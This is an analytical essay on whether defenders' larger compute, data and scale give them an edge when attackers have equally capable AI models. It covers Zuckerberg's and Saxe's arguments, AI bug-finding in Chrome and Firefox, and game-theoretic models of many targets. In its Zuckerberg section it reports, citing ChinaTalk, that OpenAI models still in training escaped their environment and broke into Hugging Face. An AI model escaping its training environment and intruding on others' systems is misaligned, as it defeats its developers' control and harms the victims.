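# Whether defenders' larger compute and resources turn equal AI access into a defensive edge

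## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

AI models can help people break into computer systems, run frauds and plan other attacks, and they can help others prevent those attacks. Some advocates of wide access to AI argue that it favors defenders, because governments and large companies are much richer than criminals. These defenders can run a model for longer, give it better data, and act on the results across millions of machines. Critics reply that defenders have to guard every opening because an attacker needs only one.

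Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of the technology company Meta, puts the optimistic case in a sentence or two in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of August 2026. Written out in full, it is an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers and defenders can use AI models of about the same capability.
2. Defenders have far more resources: compute (the computing power used to train or run a model), money, data, staff, and the power to change systems at scale.
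3. Those resources turn into protection.
4. The protection reaches the targets that attackers choose.
5. So equal access favors defense on balance.

Equal access here means that both sides have similar models, even if one can spend more on running them. Privileged access means that defenders have a better model or get it earlier. Meta treats the two together, adding that defenders will sometimes also have more advanced models. If a company secures its software with a model that no attacker can use, its success is evidence that privileged access helps defenders, but it provides little evidence about the claim above.

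### Terms from computer security

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending, for a given kind of attack and given levels of spending. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the phrase to military and strategic studies, where it compares what each side must invest to win. If a $20 pair of bolt cutters opens a $50 bicycle lock, the balance favors the thief, but the owner may be able to stop the thief by buying a much better lock. Similarly, a defender with a hundred times the attacker's money could come out ahead even if attacking were ten times cheaper than defending, and the claim relies on that possibility.

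An attack surface is the set of points at which someone could attack a system or a society. For a household, it includes the router, the phones, the doorbell camera and any relative who could be tricked into revealing a password over the phone. A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker knows of and the defender does not, such as a bug in a phone's messaging app that a thief finds before the manufacturer does. A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw. Phone updates are often patches, and an owner who keeps postponing them stays exposed to the flaws they fix.

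An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run privately and modify. For example, a student can download R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and run it on a home computer. DeepSeek cannot see what the student asks or take the model back. Such models are much of the reason Premise 1 is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, and noted that attackers who use open-weight models can work offline, beyond any provider's oversight.

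### Why the conclusion needs all four premises

Similar AI models do not by themselves give either side an edge. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats the attack surface as a queue of flaws, which join at some rate and leave when an attacker exploits them or a defender removes them. In a simple queue of this kind, if AI makes flaws arrive, get exploited and get removed four times as fast, the average length of the queue stays the same. In the paper's example where only attackers use AI, the expected attack surface grows substantially.

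An experiment supports the same conclusion. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked and defended the same targets under identical conditions. When a defense counted as successful only if it also kept the service running, the difference between the attackers' rate of breaking in and the defenders' rate of success was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the two sides were equal, but it is evidence against the idea that attackers always start ahead. The contests test premise 1 without premise 2, since neither side had more resources.

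The advantage therefore has to come from premise 2. According to a commentary at Tech Policy Press, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. But they rent much of it out, so we can't infer from this figure what a hospital spends on its defense or what the gang attacking it spends.

It is also not obvious that spending protects, as premise 3 requires. There is some direct evidence that it can. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, used several leading models to search its own systems for flaws, and each model found some worth patching. AISI expects that larger token budgets could uncover more. But attackers respond to what defenders do. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a theoretical model of a cybersecurity arms race, assumes that an attacker's AI works partly by wearing down the defender's AI. The more AI a defender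 deploys, the more there is to wear down, so each defensive investment also raises the attacker's return on investing. Extra defense can still help in such a model, but by less than it would if attackers did not respond.

Premise 4 can fail even where the other three hold, because a bank's security doesn't protect the clinic next door. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* discusses "trailing-edge" organizations, which are slow to adopt new defenses, and notes that there are already more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit. Some of these organizations may have stayed safe only because attackers were busy elsewhere, and cheap AI labor would erode that protection. Defenders also often need more reliable tools than attackers, who can use one that fails half the time. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI security tools lack standard quality checks, which makes it hard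 for defenders to adopt them where reliability is essential.

### How the same model gives unequal power

Inference means running a trained model, and inference compute is the computing power used to do it. People usually measure it in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, which are often whole words or parts of words. With more inference compute, a model can reason longer about one problem or make more attempts at it, or more copies of the model can work at once.

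Suppose an extortionist and an online shop use the same model to look for flaws in the shop's website. The extortionist can pay for 1 million tokens and the shop for 100 million. Suppose a search that uses 1 million tokens has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw. The extortionist can run one search and the shop a hundred. If the results are independent, the shop's chance of finding the flaw is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The shop can also run its searches at the same time on separate copies of the model and finish as soon as the extortionist does.

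Short searches won't find some flaws, however often anyone repeats them. The shop can instead use its tokens for one long investigation. AISI found that models solved around 8% of a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks only when the budget was 10 million tokens or more, and a few of those tasks needed up to 50 million. If the website's flaw is like that, the shop has a fair chance of finding it and the extortionist has almost none.

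Larger studies support the general pattern. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. For the five sets outside cybersecurity, they gave each run 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens. Scores rose substantially in several fields, and they found the same effect when they reanalyzed earlier cybersecurity results. Newer models gained more from very large budgets than older ones did, which suggests that a gap in spending could matter more as models improve.

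A defender's strength grows more slowly than its budget, though. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated targets, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture and an industrial control system that takes seven. Performance rose "log-linearly" with inference compute, and the researchers saw no plateau. Each tenfold increase in compute added roughly the same amount of performance, so a hundredfold increase would add about twice as much as a tenfold one.

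How the budget is used also matters. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among parallel attempts helped most with self-contained questions and least with tasks in which the model works step by step in a persistent computer environment, as a hacker does. There is little evidence on how well cooperating copies of a model perform. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) collects success rates for groups of one, four and sixteen agents on cybersecurity tasks, and finds them consistent with larger groups doing better but too few to establish a rule.

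Most of these cybersecurity results measure how well a model attacks. A defender can benefit from that ability by attacking its own systems first and repairing the flaws it finds, but the repair is extra work that the attacker doesn't have to do. The shop's advantage also depends on having only one website. If it has a hundred and divides its tokens evenly among them, it uses no more on each than the extortionist uses on the one he attacks.

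### Who the attackers are

Premise 2 is most secure when the attackers are lone individuals, who have little money and often little skill. AI mainly helps them make up for the lack of skill. Bengio and colleagues describe underground markets that sell ready-made AI attack tools to people who could not have built them.

Criminal groups have more money and can reinvest what they steal. Because they want profit, a defender can stop many of them by making attacks cost more than they earn, even if attacks remain possible. Their shortage of staff may matter less than it used to. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that one attacker had used the developer's models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with humans stepping in only for critical decisions.

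Terrorist groups are usually poor compared with the governments they attack, but an attack can serve their purposes without making money, and one success may be enough. Meta suggests that the weaker financial motive may explain why biological and chemical attacks have been rare while cyberattacks are common. If so, such attacks are rare because few people want to carry them out, which offers little reassurance about those who do.

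The claim is weakest when the attacker is a state. A state can own data centers, employ thousands of specialists, stockpile zero-days and wait years for an opportunity. Against a company or a smaller country, it may well be the richer side. In that case premise 2 is false, and the rest of the argument favors the attacker. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that even AI data centers may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. States can also threaten their own citizens. When Zuckerberg made a version of the claim in 2024, TIME quoted Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, who objected that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian governments would use such models to hold on to power.

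### What counts as an edge

The claim that defense has the edge could mean that fewer attacks succeed, that attacks do less total damage, or that no single attack is catastrophic. Defense can improve on the first two measures and get worse on the third. Imagine a country that suffers 1,000 successful attacks a year at $1 million each, a total of $1 billion. Better defenses cut the number to 100, of which 99 still cost $1 million each and one, on the power grid, costs $500 million. Successful attacks have fallen by 90% and total damage by about 40%, but the country has suffered its first catastrophic attack.

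Defensive spending can even help to bring this about. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a defender who divides a fixed budget B between detection (D) and prevention (P). Detection reduces ordinary, reversible harm but pushes attackers toward targets where the harm is irreversible. Prevention reduces the chance of catastrophe. The total risk is

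b·e^(−D) + λ(1 + δD)·e^(−2P), with D + P = B,

where b is the ordinary harm with no detection, λ is the attacker's capability, and δ is how strongly detection diverts attackers toward irreversible targets. To see how it behaves, set b, λ and δ to 1 and the budget to 2. With everything spent on prevention, ordinary harm is 1 and the catastrophic part of the risk is about 0.02. With everything spent on detection, ordinary harm drops to 0.14, but the catastrophic part climbs to 3, partly because attackers have changed targets and partly because nothing is left for prevention. An even split gives 0.37 and 0.27, a lower total than either extreme. Against a capable enough attacker (λ above about 18, with these numbers) the best choice is to put the whole budget into prevention and accept the ordinary harm.

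The model isn't based on data, and its exact form is a modeling choice. But the mechanism it describes is plausible, and it means that we can't tell from a fall in everyday attacks whether a society is safer from the worst ones.

People take three main positions on this question. The first is that defenders' larger resources give them the edge, because they can find and close openings faster than poorer attackers can use them. The second is that attackers need only one gap to succeed, so they can concentrate on the weakest target while defenders must spread their resources over every target. The third is that the outcome depends on how much both sides spend, with attackers gaining while defenses are thin and defenders gaining once they can cover nearly everything.

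## The case that larger resources will win

Mark Zuckerberg made this argument in July 2024, in an essay he published with a new series of Llama models, which Meta let anyone download. He argued that open models reduce accidental harm because more people can inspect them. He also addressed deliberate misuse, writing in a passage TIME quoted that if everyone has similar models, states and large organizations can use their greater computing power to keep wrongdoers with fewer resources in check.

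The argument from larger resources covers only attackers who are poorer than the defenders. On China, Zuckerberg argued instead that most technology companies are too insecure to stop it from stealing their models, so closing the models would mostly deprive startups, universities and small businesses of them. That is a reason to doubt that secrecy would work, but it doesn't provide a defense against a state that has the models. Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that Zuckerberg's answer to the threat of theft was to give the technology away.

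### Zuckerberg's 2026 essay

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg compares AI with policing. People in a free society can own tools that do harm, he writes, but the police and the military have more weapons and gather more intelligence. He argues that AI will add to this lead, because defenders will have the compute to draw "significantly more intelligence from the same models" and will sometimes have better models too.

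He also imagines a "cybersecurity superintelligence", an AI far better at security than any human. If only one person had it, that person could break into almost any technical system. If everyone had it, he argues, every system would become more secure than it is today, because people would use the AI to strengthen and update all of them.

This thought experiment does not involve the resource gap. It assumes that people who can find flaws will also repair them, but an owner whose router no longer gets manufacturer updates gains little from learning what is wrong with it. The comparison also leaves out the option of giving the AI to defenders first, which might be safer than either extreme.

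Zuckerberg also has a practical reason for supporting wide access. Governments and large firms won't look after every small system, so the owners of those systems need capable AI themselves. His example is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which used widely available models to patch flaws while it dealt with a break-in. According to ChinaTalk, a policy newsletter and podcast, the intruders were models OpenAI was still training that had escaped their training environment. So the defender had weaker AI than the attacker, and open models helped it recover but hadn't kept the intruders out.

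For the near term, Zuckerberg proposes that AI companies give governments a head start by sharing training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and lending technical staff. Government engineers could then find and patch flaws in critical systems before the public gets the finished model. He doesn't want this to delay releases, because he thinks the United States could lose its lead with even a month's delay.

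The proposal is a form of privileged access, which suggests that Zuckerberg doesn't expect equal access to be enough on the day a new model comes out. It may also give less protection than it appears to. A checkpoint is usually weaker than the finished model, so government engineers could miss flaws that attackers find after the release. The head start might also be too short for the repairs, since its length would depend on when the company shares the checkpoint.

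### Saxe's version

Joshua Saxe made a more detailed case in July 2026. He had spent about four years at Meta, where he became the technical lead for AI security, before leaving earlier that year to co-found a startup called Abundant Security. The startup uses AI to find companies' security weaknesses and get them fixed, according to *Abundant Security*, a page by its investor Cowboy Ventures. It therefore stands to profit if defenders adopt AI.

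In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have far more GPUs (the chips that run AI models), and control the software and infrastructure under attack. They can therefore test a program with AI before an attacker sees it. He adds that defenders have more to gain from AI, because a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organization it wants with traditional techniques, while defenders are losing and have a strong reason to change.

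Saxe also told ChinaTalk that defenders had used AI to fix tens of thousands of flaws, while attackers still mostly tricked people or exploited known bugs. This is some evidence that defenders have gained more so far, but attackers may not have needed the new tools yet. Saxe points out that criminal gangs are businesses that adopt technology at their own pace, and that a large rise in damage could still come even though it hasn't yet.

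His point about GPUs is weaker than his point about control. In the same interview he said that attackers don't need a data center, because someone can already run a model close to the frontier on equipment that fits in a bedroom. If a modest amount of compute is enough to attack, a defender with a thousand times more benefits only if the extra compute finds or blocks things that a smaller amount would miss. Control of the target is harder for an attacker to get than compute, because the vendor of a program can search it before release and change it, and an attacker can't.

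Small organizations also tend to have few defenders. Saxe told ChinaTalk that a large bank may have hundreds of security staff, while a regional hospital network may have two IT workers, one of whom has learned some security. Organizations like the hospital network are often the victims of attacks.

In a March 2026 post, *Dual-use AI security tools advantage attackers*, Saxe worried that the best AI tools were for finding flaws, while purely defensive tools lagged behind. This is compatible with his July argument that defenders would win by becoming better at using AI. Together, the two posts suggest that resources favor defenders only once someone has built the tools to apply them.

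### More runs of the same model

Resources could turn into protection in four ways, and the simplest is to run the same model more often. Google does this on a large scale for its Chrome browser. In early 2026, it built a system that used its Gemini model to search Chrome's code, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). The system can go over the same code several times, because a model may miss a flaw on one pass and catch it on the next. It found one flaw that had been in the code for more than 13 years and could have let an attacker read files on a user's computer. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 releases combined.

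Extra runs alone don't explain Google's results. Google also gave the models more information about Chrome, added a second AI agent to criticize the first one's findings, and used AI to write candidate repairs. By March, outsiders had also sent Google more bug reports than in all of 2025. Google hasn't specified which versions of Gemini it used, so it is unclear whether attackers had equally capable models. The case shows what a rich defender can do with AI, but it doesn't isolate the effect of larger resources when both sides have the same AI.

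More searching should help the defender more than the attacker because of a change from sparse to dense sampling, which Chauvin describes in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*. When a program has many flaws and each side finds only a few, the two sides mostly find different ones, so the attacker's finds remain usable. Once the defender can search densely, it will already have found most of what the attacker finds.

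Suppose an attacker knows of five flaws, and the defender has independently found and fixed a share *d* of all the flaws in the program. The chance that at least one of the attacker's five still works is 1 − *d*^5. This is nearly 100% if the defender has fixed 10% of the flaws, about 41% at 90%, and about 5% at 99%. More runs can give the defender an edge, but most of it comes only after the defender has fixed most of the flaws. Chauvin expects AI to favor defenders eventually, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which patches reach users too slowly.

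Google was still fixing hundreds of security bugs in each Chrome release by the summer. SecurityWeek reported 370 security fixes in Chrome 151, which took the year's total past 1,800, and Chrome 152, released in August, had 327 more (Google, 2026). Both numbers are below the average of 536 for Chrome 149 and 150. Bugs might be getting scarcer, but Google was also moving to more frequent releases, which leaves less time for fixes to accumulate.

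### Earlier or better models

The most striking numbers come from defenders with models that attackers lacked. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports two searches of the Firefox browser with models from the AI company Anthropic. The first used Claude Opus 4.6 and led to fixes for 22 security bugs. The second led to 271 fixes, using an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, that Anthropic gave Mozilla. Anthropic gave other selected organizations similar access through Project Glasswing.

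The twelvefold increase may not all come from the better model, since Mozilla wasn't running a controlled comparison and may have searched more thoroughly the second time. But it is large enough to suggest that a head start on a new model can help defenders a great deal. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when attackers get the same model on the same day.

Mozilla also makes an argument that could hold under equal access. In the past, human experts could find flaws that automated tools missed, and an attacker could pay for months of expert work to find just one. If AI makes every flaw cheap to find, the attacker loses this advantage. Mozilla believes Firefox has a finite number of flaws because it was designed for humans to understand, and Mozilla had seen no AI-discovered bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It concludes that defenders "finally have a chance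 to win, decisively." Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees, assuming defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly.

Mozilla warns that if AI writes more and more of the code, programs may become too complicated for humans to follow, and bugs could become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

AI companies can also reserve specialized models for approved users. Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* puts the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber on advanced offensive-security tasks at roughly 95%, compared with 1.5% to 2% for standard models. Standard models may score so low partly because they refuse to help with attacks. Either way, an approved defender could do things an ordinary customer couldn't.

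Access can be unequal even when a model is on general sale. PentesterLab (2026), a company that trains security testers, points out that some professional attackers can't send their targets or code to an outside provider because they must keep their work secret. They have to use an open-weight model they can run themselves, while a company can let the best commercial model search its own code. Saxe makes a similar point about criminals, who risk detection if they rely on a monitored service. But some attackers accept that risk. In 2025, one intruder used a commercial model to automate most of an operation.

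### Private data

Defenders often have information that attackers lack, such as unpublished source code, logs from their own networks and records of past attacks. Google gave its bug-finding system a library of all previously identified flaws in Chrome and the full history of changes to its code. Most of this is public, since the browser is built on open-source code, so an attacker could assemble much the same library. The advantage would be greater for a bank whose software nobody outside has seen.

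Spam filtering is an older example. In 2019, Google said that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software, and that new machine-learning models were catching about 100 million additional spam messages a day. Having more data helps because spammers send messages in bulk. When a few users mark a message as spam, Gmail can learn from their reports and protect everyone else from similar messages, while each spammer sees only a small part of what the filter has learned.

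The 99.9% is Google's own figure, and no filter operator can count spam that nobody recognized. The figure is good evidence that a large store of data can protect people, but Google announced it before spammers had wide access to capable language models, so it doesn't show whether the advantage holds when both sides have equal access to today's AI. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a similar history across cybersecurity, where AI has traditionally helped defenders scale up their work and respond in real time, but it warns that newer models may help attackers more.

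Mistakes in spam filtering are also unusually easy to recover from. If spammers send 10 billion messages and the filter stops 99.9%, 10 million still get through, but most do little damage and the filter can learn from them. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton objects that Zuckerberg doesn't explain how his approach would handle a harm that society can't fix by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack.

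Defenders' largest untapped gain may come from their logs. ChinaTalk quotes Saxe as saying that even the largest cloud companies have only dozens or scores of people watching their networks for intruders. Software flags suspicious activity, but a person has to work out whether someone has broken in. Saxe thinks tens of thousands of AI agents could do this work. An attacker couldn't match that by buying compute, because the logs belong to the defender. Saxe gives no measurements of how well this works in practice.

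### The power to act at scale

Some defenders can change millions of systems at once. Chrome downloads its updates in the background, so one repair by Google can protect people who have never heard of the flaw. Google says it needs one to two days to assess and fix a flaw, then test and release the repair. The repair takes effect only when each user restarts the browser, and that wait can be longer than all of Google's work. Google is testing ways to apply most updates without a restart.

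Companies can also shut attackers out of their services. Google disables accounts that misuse Gemini. It also reports that it discovered an exploit an attacker planned to use widely, and that it may have prevented the attack. Governments can go further and arrest people. In February 2024, police from several countries moved against LockBit, a gang that locked victims' files and demanded payment to release them. Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced that police had arrested two people, taken down 34 servers and frozen more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. The gang had a new website running within a week, so even a large operation may only interrupt an attacker whose leaders remain free.

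These powers don't depend on having a better model than the attacker. Neither do private data or, where both sides use the same model, extra runs. These three advantages therefore support the claim about equal access more directly than the Firefox result does. But they belong mainly to companies and governments, which raises the question of what else those institutions might do with them.

### Whether stronger defenders are safe to have

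Hamza Tariq Chaudhry's objection that large actors aren't all benevolent applies to all of these advantages. A government that can search logs and freeze accounts to stop fraud can do the same to its critics. If greater resources give an edge, the richer side will tend to win, whoever that is. Chaudhry, who is from Pakistan, also told TIME that AI-powered attacks are a much greater danger to countries with young institutions and few resources.

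Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, two researchers in Singapore, make a similar point about Southeast Asia for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. They argue that affordable AI isn't enough where data centers, reliable electricity and digital skills are scarce. People in such places might have the same models as everyone else but still lack the resources that are supposed to make equal access safe.

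Zuckerberg wants defenders to have more power than bad actors, and he also wants a balance of power that favors individuals over institutions. These aims are compatible in principle. If criminals controlled 1% of a country's compute, governments and large firms 30%, and everyone else 69%, the institutions would have 30 times as much as the criminals, and the public would have more than twice as much as the institutions. But the public's share would be spread over millions of people who rarely act together, so any one of them who came into conflict with the government would be badly outmatched.

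Democracies deal with this imbalance mainly through courts, elections and limits on what the police may do. Zuckerberg accepts that freedom is in constant tension with a government strong enough to protect people. His two aims are consistent if these checks restrain the institutions, but spreading AI models won't do that by itself.

Who owns the compute also matters. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, argues that giving everyone a model does little to spread power if a few companies control the machines that run it. She proposes rules on fair access, publicly owned compute, and disclosure of how much each user gets. Meta promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more. Jeremy Daly, a technology writer, points out that an auction gives compute to whoever pays the most. That may help defense, since rich defenders can outbid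 most criminals, but it works against spreading power.

Zuckerberg wants AI assistants to have a private mode in which even Meta can't see what a user is doing, which would protect individuals from companies and governments. He also wants AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems. These aims conflict because Meta couldn't inspect a criminal's private conversations any more than a dissident's, so stronger privacy would reduce what defenders can gain from monitoring.

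Meta has a commercial interest in open models. Most leading AI companies keep their models closed partly because rivals could copy them, but Zuckerberg has said Meta's business doesn't rely on selling access, as Fortune (2025) reported. In his 2024 essay, he argued that an open ecosystem would benefit Meta, which had long struggled with Apple's control over what it could build for the iPhone. The company has since committed up to $145 billion in capital spending for 2026, nearly all for AI infrastructure, according to The Next Web (2026). Newton, whose fiancé works at Meta's competitor Anthropic, writes in Platformer that the 2026 essay's policy proposals closely match Meta's business interests.

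Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite incentive, as Zuckerberg pointed out in 2024. Some people outside the industry, with no stake in Meta, share his view of open models. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, who thinks shared access to open AI is important for protecting systems such as voting and public benefits. But Lane also said if everyone ended up using Meta's models, only Meta would benefit.

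## The case that one gap is enough

On October 12, 1984, the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed the Brighton hotel where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for her party's conference. The bomb killed five people, but Thatcher survived. Later that morning the IRA claimed responsibility in a statement that TheJournal.ie quotes: "we only have to be lucky once; you will have to be lucky always."

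Writers on computer security make the same point about hackers and call it the defender's dilemma. *Writing Secure Code*, a Microsoft Press manual from 2002, lists four principles under that name. The defender must protect every point and can prepare only for known attacks, while the attacker can choose the weakest point and look for unknown flaws. The defender must also always be alert, and must follow rules that the attacker can break. A report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, later used the phrase as its title, *The Defender's Dilemma* (Libicki, Ablon and Webb, 2015). The New York Cyber Task Force included the attacker's need to find only one flaw in its list of the main reasons networks are hard to defend, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site.

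AI could weaken the second and third of the manual's principles. Defenders can now search for unknown flaws themselves, as Google and Mozilla have done, and software can monitor a network all night. But the first principle still holds, and it is the one that challenges the claim that greater resources give defenders an edge, because even a large budget must cover everything that needs protection.

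### The arithmetic of many targets

Suppose a defender has N targets, and an attacker who tries any one of them succeeds with probability p. If the results are independent, the chance that the attacker gets into at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of breaching each of 100 targets, the chance of at least one breach is 63%. To keep the total risk at 1% across 1,000 targets, the defender would have to reduce the chance of a breach at each one to about 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

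The same formula covers repeated attempts on a single target, which is closer to what the IRA meant. A plot with a 5% chance of killing a prime minister will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of 20 such plots succeeds is 64%.

The formula assumes that the attacker tries every target. A burglar who has time for only one house has a 1% chance of getting in, however many houses there are. Human hackers have also been limited by time, and cheap AI labor could remove that limit.

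It also assumes that the targets fail independently. Suppose instead that 100 companies use the same software, and there is a 1% chance it has a flaw that lets an attacker into all of them. The chance of at least one breach falls from 63% to 1%. The average number of breaches is still one, but if the flaw exists, all 100 companies can be breached at once.

### Adding resources

The value of p depends on how much each side spends. Economists who study conflict often use a rule that works like a lottery, in which each side's chance of winning a target equals its share of the total effort spent there. If the attacker puts a budget of A on one target, and the defender spreads D evenly over N targets, the attacker's chance of success is

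A / (A + D/N).

A defender with 100 times the attacker's budget loses 91% of the time when there are 1,000 targets to protect, but 9% of the time when there are 10. The odds are even at 100 targets, because the defender then spends as much on each target as the attacker spends on one. To hold the attacker to a 1% chance of success across 1,000 targets, the defender would need 99,000 times the attacker's budget. The rule treats a dollar of attack and a dollar of defense as equally effective, which is a reasonable way to represent equal access to AI.

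Even a single large program can have this problem, since each flaw in it is a separate way in. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) imagined two people testing the same software. Paddy works for the IRA and wants the British Army's list of informers in Belfast. Brian works for the army and has to stop him. The software has 1 million flaws, each of which would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which give him 10 million hours a year.

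In a year, Paddy finds about one flaw. Brian finds far more, but probably not Paddy's. Anderson wrote that Brian would find 100,000 flaws and so have a 10% chance of knowing about Paddy's, but Anderson's assumptions give about 10,000 flaws and a 1% chance. At that rate, Brian would need about 230 years to find 90% of the flaws.

Brian's search is too sparse, in Chauvin's sense, to overlap much with Paddy's. If AI let Brian test 100 times as much, he would reach 90% in a little over two years. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have built a general model of how heavy investment can shift the balance toward defense in this way.

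Anderson considered three ways the defender's disadvantage might shrink. First, perhaps only 1% of the flaws matter for security. Paddy would then need 100 helpers to find one a year, which is still a hundredth of Brian's effort. Second, a single change might remove many flaws at once. For example, half of them might be the same kind of memory error, which a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) could prevent. Third, engineers could make the part of the system that security depends on small enough to check completely. Anderson doubted that this would happen soon, because it would make work harder for the outside developers whom software companies want to attract.

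He also pointed out that a rich defender may prefer to leave a gap open. An American intelligence agency that found a flaw in Windows could report it and protect 250 million Americans, or keep quiet and use it to spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese. The agency would get credit for what it learned abroad, and its superiors would probably never hear of the attacks it failed to prevent at home.

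### When both sides choose their best strategy

Game theorists study what happens when each side chooses its best strategy and expects the other to do the same. The defender may then spread its money unevenly, and the attacker may divide its resources among several targets.

The oldest model of this kind is the Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel introduced in 1921. Two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's plans. Whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it, and each commander wants to win as many as possible. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, survey such games, including Roberson's 2006 solution for sides of unequal strength.

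Suppose the weaker side has a tenth of the stronger side's forces and there are more than 20 battlefields. Its best strategy is to send nothing to about 90% of them, chosen at random, and to fight for the other 10% on equal terms. It wins half of those, or 5% of the total. The stronger side sends something everywhere but varies the amount, so that the weaker side can't tell where its forces are thin. With enough battlefields, the weaker side wins a share equal to half the ratio of its forces to the stronger side's. With few enough, the stronger side can match the weaker side's entire force on every battlefield and wins them all. *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2008) gives formulas for the range in between.

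The table applies both approaches to a defender with 100 times the attacker's resources.

| Number of targets | Even spread: chance of losing the one target attacked | Blotto game: average number of targets lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 0 |
| 100 | 50% | 0 |
| 150 | 60% | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 50 |

In the Blotto game with 100 targets, the defender loses none. The larger force at each target always wins and the defender wins ties, so a poorer attacker can't get lucky. With 1,000 targets, the defender loses five and keeps 99.5%. That result would be excellent against card fraud but terrible if each target were a store of nerve gas.

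If the attacker wants as much total value as possible and the lottery rule applies, the number of targets doesn't matter. In a game that Friedman solved in 1958, both sides spread their resources in proportion to each target's value. An attacker with a hundredth of the defender's resources wins about 1% of the total value, whether there are ten targets or 10,000.

A defender does much worse when it has to hold every front. In Clark and Konrad's *Asymmetric Conflict* (2007), the attacker needs to win on only one front, so the defender must win on all of them. Even if the defender has an advantage on each front, its expected gain falls to zero when there are many fronts. In some cases it surrenders without committing any resources, because a full defense would take more than it is worth.

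In this model, neither side has a fixed budget. Each spends according to what it could gain, so the odds depend on the stakes. Suppose breaking into a company's network would make a gang $1 million, and keeping the gang out is worth $100 million to the company. With ten ways into the network, the formulas in Kovenock and Roberson's survey give the gang about a 9% chance of success. With 100 ways in, the gang succeeds 63% of the time, even though the company spends about $37 million on defense, 100 times what the gang spends on the attack. The company's expected benefit, after subtracting that cost, is less than $400,000.

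Kovenock and Roberson solved the same conflict in 2009 under the rule that the larger effort always wins. Under that rule, the attacker never hits more than one target at a time and may choose not to attack at all. With the stakes above and ten ways in, the gang attacks only 10% of the time and succeeds in half of those attacks. With 100 ways in, it always attacks and still succeeds half the time. Part of the defender's protection therefore comes from deterrence, which it loses as the number of openings grows.

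These games suggest that the attacker's aim can matter as much as its budget. A defender with far more resources can limit the losses from criminals who want to rob as many people as possible. The IRA's boast applies better to attackers who need only one success, such as terrorists, or spies who want a particular secret stored in many places.

### Defenses that protect every target at once

All the results above assume that protecting one target does nothing for the others. But a company can write a software fix once and send it to every customer. For a shared defense like this, D/N in the formula becomes D, so the attacker's chance of success is A / (A + D). A defender with 100 times the attacker's budget then loses about 1% of the time, whether it has ten targets or a million.

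Even a partly shared defense can make a large difference. If a defender with 1,000 targets puts a tenth of its budget into shared protection and divides the rest evenly among the targets, the attacker's chance of success falls from 91% to 9%.

Kovenock and Roberson describe a game in which only one side can invest in "infrastructure", meaning something that adds the same force at every battlefield for a single price. Without it, two equally efficient sides would compete until neither expected to gain anything. With it, the side that can invest expects a gain of

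nI − c,

where n is the number of battlefields, I is the force added at each one, and c is the price. This is what the side saves by not buying the same protection separately for each battlefield. If a $1 million investment does the work of $10,000 spent at each site, it saves nothing with 100 sites and $9 million with 1,000. A long list of targets, which is a burden when the defense is divided, makes a shared defense more valuable.

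A shared defense protects only against the attacks it was designed for. A browser fix won't help an employee who reads a password to a stranger over the phone. A shared defense can also fail everywhere at once, since an attacker who gets around a filter guarding a million inboxes can reach all of them. And because it protects people who haven't paid for it, each may wait for someone else to pay.

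### Attacks that need several steps

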